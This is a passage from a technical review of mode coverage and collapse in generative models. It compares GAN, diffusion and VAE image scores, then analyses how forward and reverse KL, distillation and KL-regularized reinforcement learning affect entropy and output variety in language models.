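Model size also affects coverage. BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL have 112 and 166 million parameters, while DiT has 675 million. iMF, a one-step flow model, comes in four sizes. Its recall falls from 0.33 at 610 million parameters to 0.16 at 89 million, and its Chamfer-Coverage worsens from 54.5 to 59.0. The smallest iMF has slightly lower recall than StyleGAN-XL, so size could account for perhaps half of the Chamfer-Coverage gap between StyleGAN-XL and DiT.

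### Faces and bedrooms

*CADMA* and Salvy and colleagues scored an older group of models, using images that Stein and colleagues released in 2023. Two of the datasets, FFHQ (70,000 photographs of faces) and LSUN Bedroom, have no classes.

The collapse score in *CADMA* counts surplus realistic images, so a model that generates mostly unrealistic images can score low even if it has collapsed. The last column of the table corrects for this by dividing the score by the share of generated images that are close to a real one.

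| Dataset | Model | Family | Capacity-aware coverage | Collapse score | Surplus among realistic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | Efficient-VDVAE | VAE | 0.417 | 0.223 | 35% |
| FFHQ | LDM | Diffusion | 0.606 | 0.067 | 10% |
| FFHQ | StyleNAT | GAN | 0.561 | 0.054 | 9% |
| FFHQ | StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 0.481 | 0.068 | 12% |
| FFHQ | Projected-GAN | GAN | 0.191 | 0.107 | 36% |
| LSUN | ADM | Diffusion | 0.687 | 0.015 | 2% |
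| LSUN | DDPM | Diffusion | 0.439 | 0.031 | 7% |
| LSUN | StyleGAN | GAN | 0.465 | 0.111 | 19% |
| LSUN | Consistency model | Few-step | 0.288 | 0.268 | 48% |
| LSUN | Projected-GAN | GAN | 0.109 | 0.240 | 69% |

On faces, the VAE behaved like a mode-seeking model, the reverse of the textbook prediction. It had the highest collapse score of the nine models tested. The correction changes the ranking slightly, because Projected-GAN bunches its realistic images just as much but makes fewer of them. The VAE also had the highest precision in *CADMA* and the highest Clipped Density in Salvy and colleagues, 0.42 against 0.41 for LDM.

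One possible reason is that VAEs tend to make smooth, typical faces, which lie close to many real ones. Sampling the codes at a lower temperature would have the same effect, and neither paper gives the temperature it used. The result does not hold for every VAE. On CIFAR-10, an earlier VAE called NVAE had a Clipped Density of 0.00, as one would expect from a model that spreads its samples too widely.

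The face scores may be less reliable than the others. Salvy and colleagues compared their metrics with how often people mistook generated images for real ones. They found correlations above 0.8 on the other three datasets but no significant correlation on FFHQ, the face dataset.

On bedrooms, the consistency model had the highest collapse score, even though consistency distillation preserved variety in the text-to-image comparison described earlier. The best diffusion model led on every measure. Salvy and colleagues conclude that diffusion models outperformed GANs on all four of their datasets. This is true of the best models in each family but not of every pair. For example, StyleGAN's Clipped Density on bedrooms was 0.48, higher than that of the diffusion models iDDPM (0.44) and DDPM (0.32).

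### How much depends on guidance and truncation

Every model in these comparisons has sampling settings that trade coverage for fidelity, and the papers report few of them. Vashist and colleagues ran each model with its developers' default settings and specify only DiT's guidance scale, which was 1.5. Developers often choose defaults that give a good FID, so the table may compare models at quite different trade-offs between coverage and fidelity.

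The ImageNet scores in the older collection show how large the effect can be. They include ADM, a 2021 diffusion model, with and without guidance. *CADMA* labels the guided version as classifier-free guidance.

| Model | Capacity-aware coverage | Collapse score | Surplus among realistic images | Clipped Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM, no guidance | 0.492 | 0.027 | 5% | 0.17 |
| ADM, with guidance | 0.674 | 0.034 | 5% | 0.34 |
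| DiT, guidance 1.5 | 0.786 | 0.042 | 5% | 0.74 |
| DiT, guidance 4 | 0.826 | 0.145 | 15% | 1.00 |
| BigGAN | 0.461 | 0.113 | 20% | 0.12 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 0.571 | 0.057 | 9% | 0.13 |
| GigaGAN | 0.549 | 0.044 | 7% | 0.15 |

Without guidance, ADM had lower capacity-aware coverage than StyleGAN-XL and GigaGAN, and its Clipped Density was barely above theirs. With guidance, it scored higher than all three GANs on both metrics. So the claim that diffusion models cover more of ImageNet depends partly on guidance, which supposedly reduces coverage. Guidance helps here because it moves unrealistic images back to where the data lie, which can outweigh the loss of variety.

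Strong guidance can also make a diffusion model more concentrated than a GAN. At a guidance scale of 4, DiT's collapse score was higher than any GAN's in the table. After the correction for fidelity, DiT was still more concentrated than StyleGAN-XL and GigaGAN, but less than BigGAN. These comparisons used k = 20, where even a perfect model would probably have some surplus, so the other diffusion models' 5 percent surplus may be mostly noise.

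The bedroom results are the cleanest comparison of families. The bedroom images have no class labels or prompts, so the diffusion models could not use classifier-free guidance, and Salvy and colleagues state that their StyleGAN images used no truncation. In this comparison, 19 percent of StyleGAN's realistic images were surplus, against 7 percent for DDPM and 2 percent for ADM. But StyleGAN's capacity-aware coverage was slightly higher than DDPM's, because more of DDPM's images fell outside the data. GANs' tendency to bunch their samples therefore persists without truncation or guidance, while whether diffusion models cover more depends on the diffusion model.

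Whether an autoregressive model has a higher or lower collapse score than a diffusion model depends on the sampler. *CADMA* tested VAR-d24 with its ordinary sampler and with an option called smooth sampling. The collapse score was 0.036 with the ordinary sampler and 0.068 with smooth sampling, compared with 0.042 for DiT at a guidance scale of 1.5. Switching samplers therefore changed the score by about five times the difference between DiT and VAR-d24 with its ordinary sampler. Smooth sampling also raised capacity-aware coverage from 0.800 to 0.849. None of the comparisons varied guidance or truncation across its full range for every model, which a comparison of whole curves would require.

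## Do language models seek modes after distillation and reinforcement learning?

Language models go through more stages of training than most image models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. This is maximum likelihood training, so it minimizes the forward KL between the text and the model. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on example answers, again by maximum likelihood. They may also distill it from a larger model, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Much of the concentration in the model's outputs after these later stages comes from the distribution that training aims at, rather than from the direction of the KL, although a common claim is that pretraining produces a mode-covering model and the later stages make it mode-seeking.

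### The entropy of a student trained with forward KL

*Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) treats pretraining and fine-tuning as kinds of distillation in which the teacher is the unknown distribution that the text came from. Below, p is the teacher's distribution over the next token given the context, which is the prompt plus the text so far, and q is the student's.

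They measure concentration by entropy, H(q) = −Σ q log q, averaged over contexts. Suppose that training with forward KL has reached a point where small changes to the student no longer reduce the loss. Then, on average over the training contexts,

H(q) = H(p) + KL(p||q)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the student is on average at least as spread out as its teacher. Any excess spread measures exactly how much of the teacher's distribution the student failed to learn.

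The proof uses the fact that, at the end of training, multiplying all of the student's scores by 1 + ε cannot reduce the loss. The student turns each token's score z into a probability q = exp(z)/Z, so the derivative of the forward KL with respect to ε, at ε = 0, is the average of z under q minus the average of z under p. This difference must be zero on average over the contexts. Since log q is z minus a constant in each context, log q also has the same average under both distributions. Under q that average is −H(q), and under p it is −(H(p) + KL(p||q)), the negative of the cross-entropy training loss.

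As a small example, suppose a student cannot tell two contexts apart and has to give the same distribution for both.

| Token | Teacher, context 1 | Teacher, context 2 | Student, forward KL | Student, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.04 | 0 |

With forward KL, the best student averages the two distributions. Its entropy exceeds the teacher's by 0.35, which is also its remaining forward KL. It is overspread because it produces C in context 1, where the teacher never does. With reverse KL, the best student always produces A, the only token possible in both contexts.

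But reverse KL does not always lower entropy. Suppose instead that the teacher gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in context 1 and 0.1 and 0.9 in context 2. No token is likely in both contexts, and the best student splits its probability equally under either direction of KL. Its entropy is 0.69, about twice the teacher's 0.33.

### When reverse KL lowers entropy and when it raises it

Zucchet and Linderman found the same two regimes in a toy language model. They used it instead of the usual example, a single Gaussian fitted to two peaks, because language models choose among discrete tokens and can give several of them high probability. The vocabulary has 64 tokens. Each context is a fixed list of 128 random numbers, which the student multiplies by a matrix to get a score for every token. The teacher has a different random distribution for each context. Since all the contexts share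 the same matrix, the student can match the teacher for a few contexts but not for many.

With few contexts, the student matched the teacher, and the direction of the KL made almost no difference. With more contexts, students trained with forward KL always had higher entropy than the teacher, while those trained with reverse KL usually had lower entropy. But when there were very many contexts, or when the teacher spread its probability over many tokens, students trained with reverse KL also had higher entropy than the teacher.

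The reversal makes sense because reverse KL, as described earlier, favours both likely tokens and high entropy:

KL(q||p) = −Σ q log p − H(q)

If the teacher's distribution is nearly flat, the first term is almost the same for every token, so the second term dominates. In this limit, Zucchet and Linderman show that both directions lead to the same student, with

H(q) − H(p) ≈ (1 − h/n) · (log d − H(p))

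where h is the length of the list that represents a context, n is the number of contexts and d is the size of the vocabulary. With h = 128 and n = 2,048, the student keeps only a sixteenth of the teacher's departure from a uniform distribution. The limit does not predict where the change from lowering to raising entropy occurs.

Developers often mix the two directions, using a weight λ that runs from 0 for forward KL to 1 for reverse KL. Early in the toy model's training, entropy decreased smoothly with λ, but at the end of training it dropped abruptly at a certain λ. A small change in λ can therefore make a large difference to entropy in a long training run.

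### Measurements on full-size models

The teacher's probabilities are unknown in pretraining, but the identity has a form that doesn't need them, in which the student's average entropy should equal its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on about two million tokens per model. The two quantities matched closely at the end of pretraining for OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and for eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion. They also matched for the fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on their fine-tuning data, but no longer on the pretraining data.

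They conclude that pretrained models tend to put probability outside the support of the data and are not overconfident. The claim about overconfidence follows from the result, because the loss cannot be lower than the entropy of the text, so a model whose entropy equals its loss cannot be more concentrated than the text, on average. The claim about support is less certain. The extra probability might fall on tokens that do occur in such contexts, only less often, and a model that matched the text perfectly would also have an entropy equal to its loss.

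Fine-tuning lowered the entropy of these models because the fine-tuning data have low entropy. The objective, forward KL, is mode-covering, but it still produces a concentrated model if the target is concentrated.

In distillation, developers choose both the divergence and the text on which to compare the two models. Off-policy distillation uses text written by the teacher, and on-policy distillation uses text written by the student. Zucchet and Linderman tested forward and reverse KL with each kind of text, using three Qwen3 teachers and a student with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained on mathematics problems and then measured entropy on a separate set. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and both kinds of text. Using the student's own text raised entropy slightly, but the choice of divergence had two to three times as large an effect.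 The low entropy of on-policy distillation therefore comes mainly from the reverse KL that developers usually combine with it. Each combination had only one run per teacher, but the pattern was the same for all three.

Higher entropy made the students less accurate at a temperature of 1 because they sampled more wrong tokens. At a temperature of 0.6 with nucleus sampling, all twelve students solved slightly more problems (43.0 to 46.3 percent) than the original model (42.9 percent). Adjusting the temperature therefore removes some of the difference between the two directions.

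The effect is strongest in self-distillation, where the teacher is the same model with extra information, such as a correct solution. This information makes the teacher more certain, so the student becomes more certain by imitating it, and so does the next version of the teacher. In tests on chemistry questions with a 7-billion-parameter model, entropy collapsed with reverse KL. It also collapsed when the teacher was always the latest version of the student, but not when the teacher was a slowly updated average of earlier versions. An equal mixture of forward and reverse KL, used with an averaged teacher, kept entropy stable.

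### The dispute over reverse KL in distillation

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, introduced the argument for using reverse KL with large language models. A small student cannot represent everything its teacher might write. They preferred that it leave out rare variants, as reverse KL allows, rather than cover everything and also produce text the teacher would never write. They considered the loss of variety worthwhile where correctness matters more.

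Their students had 120 million to 7 billion parameters and learned to follow instructions. GPT-4 graded the answers, and each student's score is its total grade as a percentage of the reference answers' total. On one test set, a student with 1.3 billion parameters scored 60.7 with their method and 52.7 with ordinary distillation, while its 13-billion-parameter teacher scored 70.3. They report a negligible loss of diversity. However, unlike ordinary distillation, their method also trains on the student's own text, so it is unclear from the scores how much of the gain came from reverse KL.

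Training on their own text also sometimes led the students to produce degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, to which the teacher gave a high probability. Such text resembles the blurry pictures at the density peaks of image models. To prevent it, Gu and colleagues sampled from a mixture of the teacher's distribution (20 percent) and the student's (80 percent).

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, denied that forward and reverse KL lead to covering and seeking in this setting at all. They argue that the usual illustration depends on a continuous distribution and a student with a single peak, whereas a language model gives every token its own score. The derivatives of the two divergences with respect to the score of token j are

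forward: q_j − p_j

reverse: q_j · (log(q_j/p_j) − KL(q||p))

For both forward and reverse KL, the derivatives are zero for all tokens only if q = p. In small numerical tests, both reached the teacher's distribution after 200 to 250 epochs (passes through the training data). Real distillation runs stop after 10 or 20 epochs. At that stage, forward KL had fitted the likely tokens better, and reverse KL had fitted the unlikely ones better.

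The formulas also show why stopping early matters. If the teacher is the five-cell data and the student gives D a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, with A, B and C sharing the rest in the right ratio, the derivative with respect to D's score is −0.099 for forward KL and −0.0047 for reverse KL. Reverse KL raises D's score about 21 times more slowly at first, because its derivative is proportional to the probability the student already gives D.

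Wu and colleagues also compared students by Rouge-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. Students trained with reverse KL scored higher than those trained with forward KL in five of six comparisons, by at most 1.7 points, and students trained with their own weighted mixture of the two scored higher than either. But Rouge-L does not measure how much of the teacher's variety a student keeps, so these scores are weak evidence about mode-seeking.

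Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, reply that the proof assumes a student with enough capacity to match its teacher and training that reaches the exact optimum. Neither is likely in practice. In their numerical test, forward and reverse KL reached similar solutions with 1,000 tokens, but reverse KL converged much faster with 50,000.

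They also found a specific way in which reverse KL makes a student overconfident. Let m be the target token, and split the reverse KL into two parts:

KL(q||p) = KL over "m or not m" + (1 − q_m) · KL over the other tokens

Under reverse KL, a student with the other tokens in the wrong proportions can reduce the second part by raising q_m, without correcting those proportions. Suppose the teacher follows the five-cell data, the target is A, and the student can only divide the remaining probability equally among B, C and D. The KL over the other tokens is 0.096, and reverse KL is lowest when the student gives A a probability of 0.423, above the teacher's 0.4. Forward KL gives the second part a fixed weight of 1 − p_m, so the best probability for A stays at 0.4.

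The language model students trained with reverse KL had an average confidence of 0.91, which was higher than the teacher's, while those trained with forward KL averaged 0.75. The reverse KL students also repeated more word pairs. Their Distinct-2, the share of two-word sequences that are different, was 0.600, compared with 0.755 for forward KL. But a measure of how much a model's answers overlap with one another was almost the same for both. These results don't establish that the reverse KL students had dropped whole kinds of answer.

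Wu and colleagues are right about the optimum when every score can change freely, but a real student uses the same parameters for all contexts, so its scores cannot. In Zucchet and Linderman's toy model, tokens are discrete and the student can have several modes, yet the two directions of KL divergence still gave different results once there were too many contexts to fit. The difference therefore does not require a student with a single mode.

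### The distribution that reinforcement learning aims at

Reinforcement learning has no teacher, but it does have a target distribution. Developers start from a reference model, q_ref, and maximize the average reward R while a penalty keeps the new model q close to it:

objective = Σ q(y) R(y) − β · KL(q||q_ref)

The sum runs over all possible answers y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define the distribution

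G(y) = q_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Solving this for R gives R = β · (log G − log q_ref + log Z). If we put this into the objective, the terms with q_ref cancel and leave

objective = β log Z − β · KL(q||G)

The first term does not depend on q, so maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the reverse KL from the model to G. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the shape of G matters more than the direction of the KL. A flexible model that solves the problem perfectly matches G, which may itself be concentrated.

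For any two answers, Z cancels and the ratio of their target probabilities is

G(y₁)/G(y₂) = q_ref(y₁)/q_ref(y₂) · exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β)

Suppose two correct answers earn the same reward, and the reference model gives the common one with probability 0.9 and the rare one with probability 0.1. The exponential is then 1, so the ratio stays 9 to 1 for any β. The table shows the rare answer's share of the target for equal and unequal rewards.

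| Rewards | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 10% |
| Common answer earns 0.1 more | 3.9% | 0.0005% |
| Rare answer earns 0.1 more | 23% | 99.96% |

With a small β, a slight difference in reward concentrates the target almost entirely on one answer. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value, and at that β a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by about 10^43. The two answers are equally likely only if the rare one's reward is higher by β · log 9, which is 0.22 for β = 0.1 and 0.022 for β = 0.01.

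If the penalty uses forward KL, the target is different: β · q_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal rewards still keep their original ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with this penalty is not equivalent to minimizing a forward KL to any fixed target, so the usual expectation of mode covering does not apply.

Their title is stronger than the equal-reward case supports. When all correct answers earn the same reward, the target keeps them in the same proportions as the reference model, so it is not mode-seeking relative to that model. But it does not meet GX-Chen and colleagues' definition of a multimodal solution, which requires every correct answer to appear often. When rewards differ, as they do when a model trained on human preferences assigns them, the target does sharpen.

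### Collapse in practice and a change to the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues asked a language model with 3 billion parameters to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was correctly formatted, and anything else earned 0. They tried several penalty strengths and random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model had favoured.

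This is more collapse than their formula predicts. The two answers earned the same reward, so the target should have kept their original ratio. Unless the original model almost never answered 2, some other process must have removed that answer.

Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), increases the reward of good but rare answers. It picks the good answer z that the reference model considers most likely and gives every other good answer y the reward

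R(z) + β · log(q_ref(z)/q_ref(y))

In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the extra reward for the rare answer is β · log 9, which makes the two answers equally likely. With this change, many runs of the number task gave 1 and 2 about equally often and still used the correct format.

MARA aims for equal shares, which is not the same as covering the data. If the reference model matched the five-cell data and A to D were all good answers, the target would give each of them 0.25, so D would appear two and a half times as often as in the data. Equal shares are useful for finding several solutions, but they would misrepresent how common each one is. In a drug design test, MARA found slightly more distinct high-scoring molecules than the standard method (6,834 against 6,569 on one task), but they did not span a larger number of structurally different groups (59 against 67).

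### Does the KL penalty preserve variety?

The same formula for G has led researchers to opposite conclusions. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives G, notes that it gives every answer a positive probability if the reference model does, and concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. This is true if mode collapse means dropping a mode entirely. But in the table above, the rare answer has a share of 0.0005 percent, or one in 200,000 samples, so a user would almost never see it.

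*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to the reward part of the objective. The penalty only opposes collapse, and developers have to tune β carefully because the target is concentrated if β is too small, and the model keeps the reference model's wrong answers if β is too large. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the model's current probability of producing that outcome, so that the model produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Two equally good answers would then be equally common, whatever the reference model preferred. The penalty would only have to keep the model close to its starting point, not prevent collapse.

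### Fewer wrong answers also lower entropy

Entropy can fall during reinforcement learning because a model makes fewer mistakes, though developers often monitor entropy and treat a fall as a loss of diversity. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05, and ten wrong ones with a probability of 0.05 each. Its entropy is 2.01 nats. If training removes only the wrong answers, the correct ones have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.33 nats. The ratio between the correct answers is still 9 to 1, so they are as varied as before.

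Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that if the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, an ideal update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor.

Real updates use a limited number of samples, and the resulting noise reduces variety. Suppose a model gives each of two correct answers with probability 0.5, and chance moves the split to 0.6 and 0.4 or to 0.4 and 0.6. Averaged over the two outcomes, each answer's probability is still 0.5, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in both cases. The next update starts from the uneven split, and the losses add up over many updates. Huang and colleagues prove that the expected entropy falls at each step of a simplified procedure in which a model repeatedly trains on its own samples. The proof requires the entropy to be a concave function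 of the parameters along every update, which may not hold throughout real training.

They also reversed the procedure by giving every answer a reward of −1. Training then lowers the probability of the answers the model gives most often, which seems likely to raise entropy. The theorem still predicts that entropy falls on average, through rare but large drops, and their experiments showed such drops.

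This kind of drift could explain why the models in the number task collapsed to one answer when the target contained both. Huang and colleagues suggest applying the KL penalty only to the distribution among correct answers. Training can then remove wrong answers without a penalty, while the penalty preserves the proportions of the correct ones.

### Measuring variety in text

Entropy is easy to record during training because the model already outputs the probabilities needed to compute it, but it does not distinguish differences in wording from differences in content. A model that always gave the same answer in one of 100 equally likely wordings would have an entropy of 4.6 nats, higher than that of a model that chose evenly among 50 different answers, each with one fixed wording.

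Counting distinct answers avoids this problem. Researchers draw several answers to one prompt, group equivalent answers, and count the groups. The table shows the entropy and this count for the five cells, treating each cell as one answer.

| | Data | Dropping model | Sharpened model | Overspread model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.28 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.48 |
| Distinct answers in 10 samples | 3.51 | 2.90 | 3.02 | 4.07 |
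| Distinct realistic answers in 10 samples | 3.51 | 2.90 | 3.02 | 3.42 |
| Distinct realistic answers in 100 samples | 4.00 | 3.00 | 3.97 | 4.00 |

Like the Vendi score, entropy and the plain count rank the overspread model above the data. Removing wrong answers first corrects this. The dropping model is barely distinguishable from the sharpened one with ten samples but clearly distinguishable with 100, though at 100 the sharpened model is hard to tell from the data. A study that draws both small and large sets can therefore detect both dropping and sharpening.

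Nearest-neighbour precision and recall also work on text embeddings but, as with images, most prompts lack a reference set. General web text is a poor substitute, because a fine-tuned assistant would get low recall simply for no longer writing like web text.

GX-Chen and colleagues compared a 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers to open-ended requests before and after reinforcement learning, with a separate reward model scoring the answers. GRPO and RLOO are two standard methods for this kind of training. The comparison used three measures of variety. One, the word-sequence score, counts distinct short sequences of words and adjusts for length. Another, the embedding score, measures differences in meaning.

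| Model | Reward in training | Word-sequence variety | Embedding variety | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 15.42 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 15.33 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The three measures gave different results for ordinary reinforcement learning. The wording became more varied, the meanings became less varied, and the number of distinct answers hardly changed relative to its standard error of about 0.25. The fall in the embedding score is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. But none of the measures accounts for the quality of the answers, so some of the original model's variety may have come from poor ones.

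GX-Chen and colleagues cite eleven earlier studies that found less varied output after this kind of training, in areas such as creative writing, random choices and reasoning. Their own table shows a milder effect on one small model. Measuring variety in wording would have led to the opposite conclusion from measuring variety in meaning.
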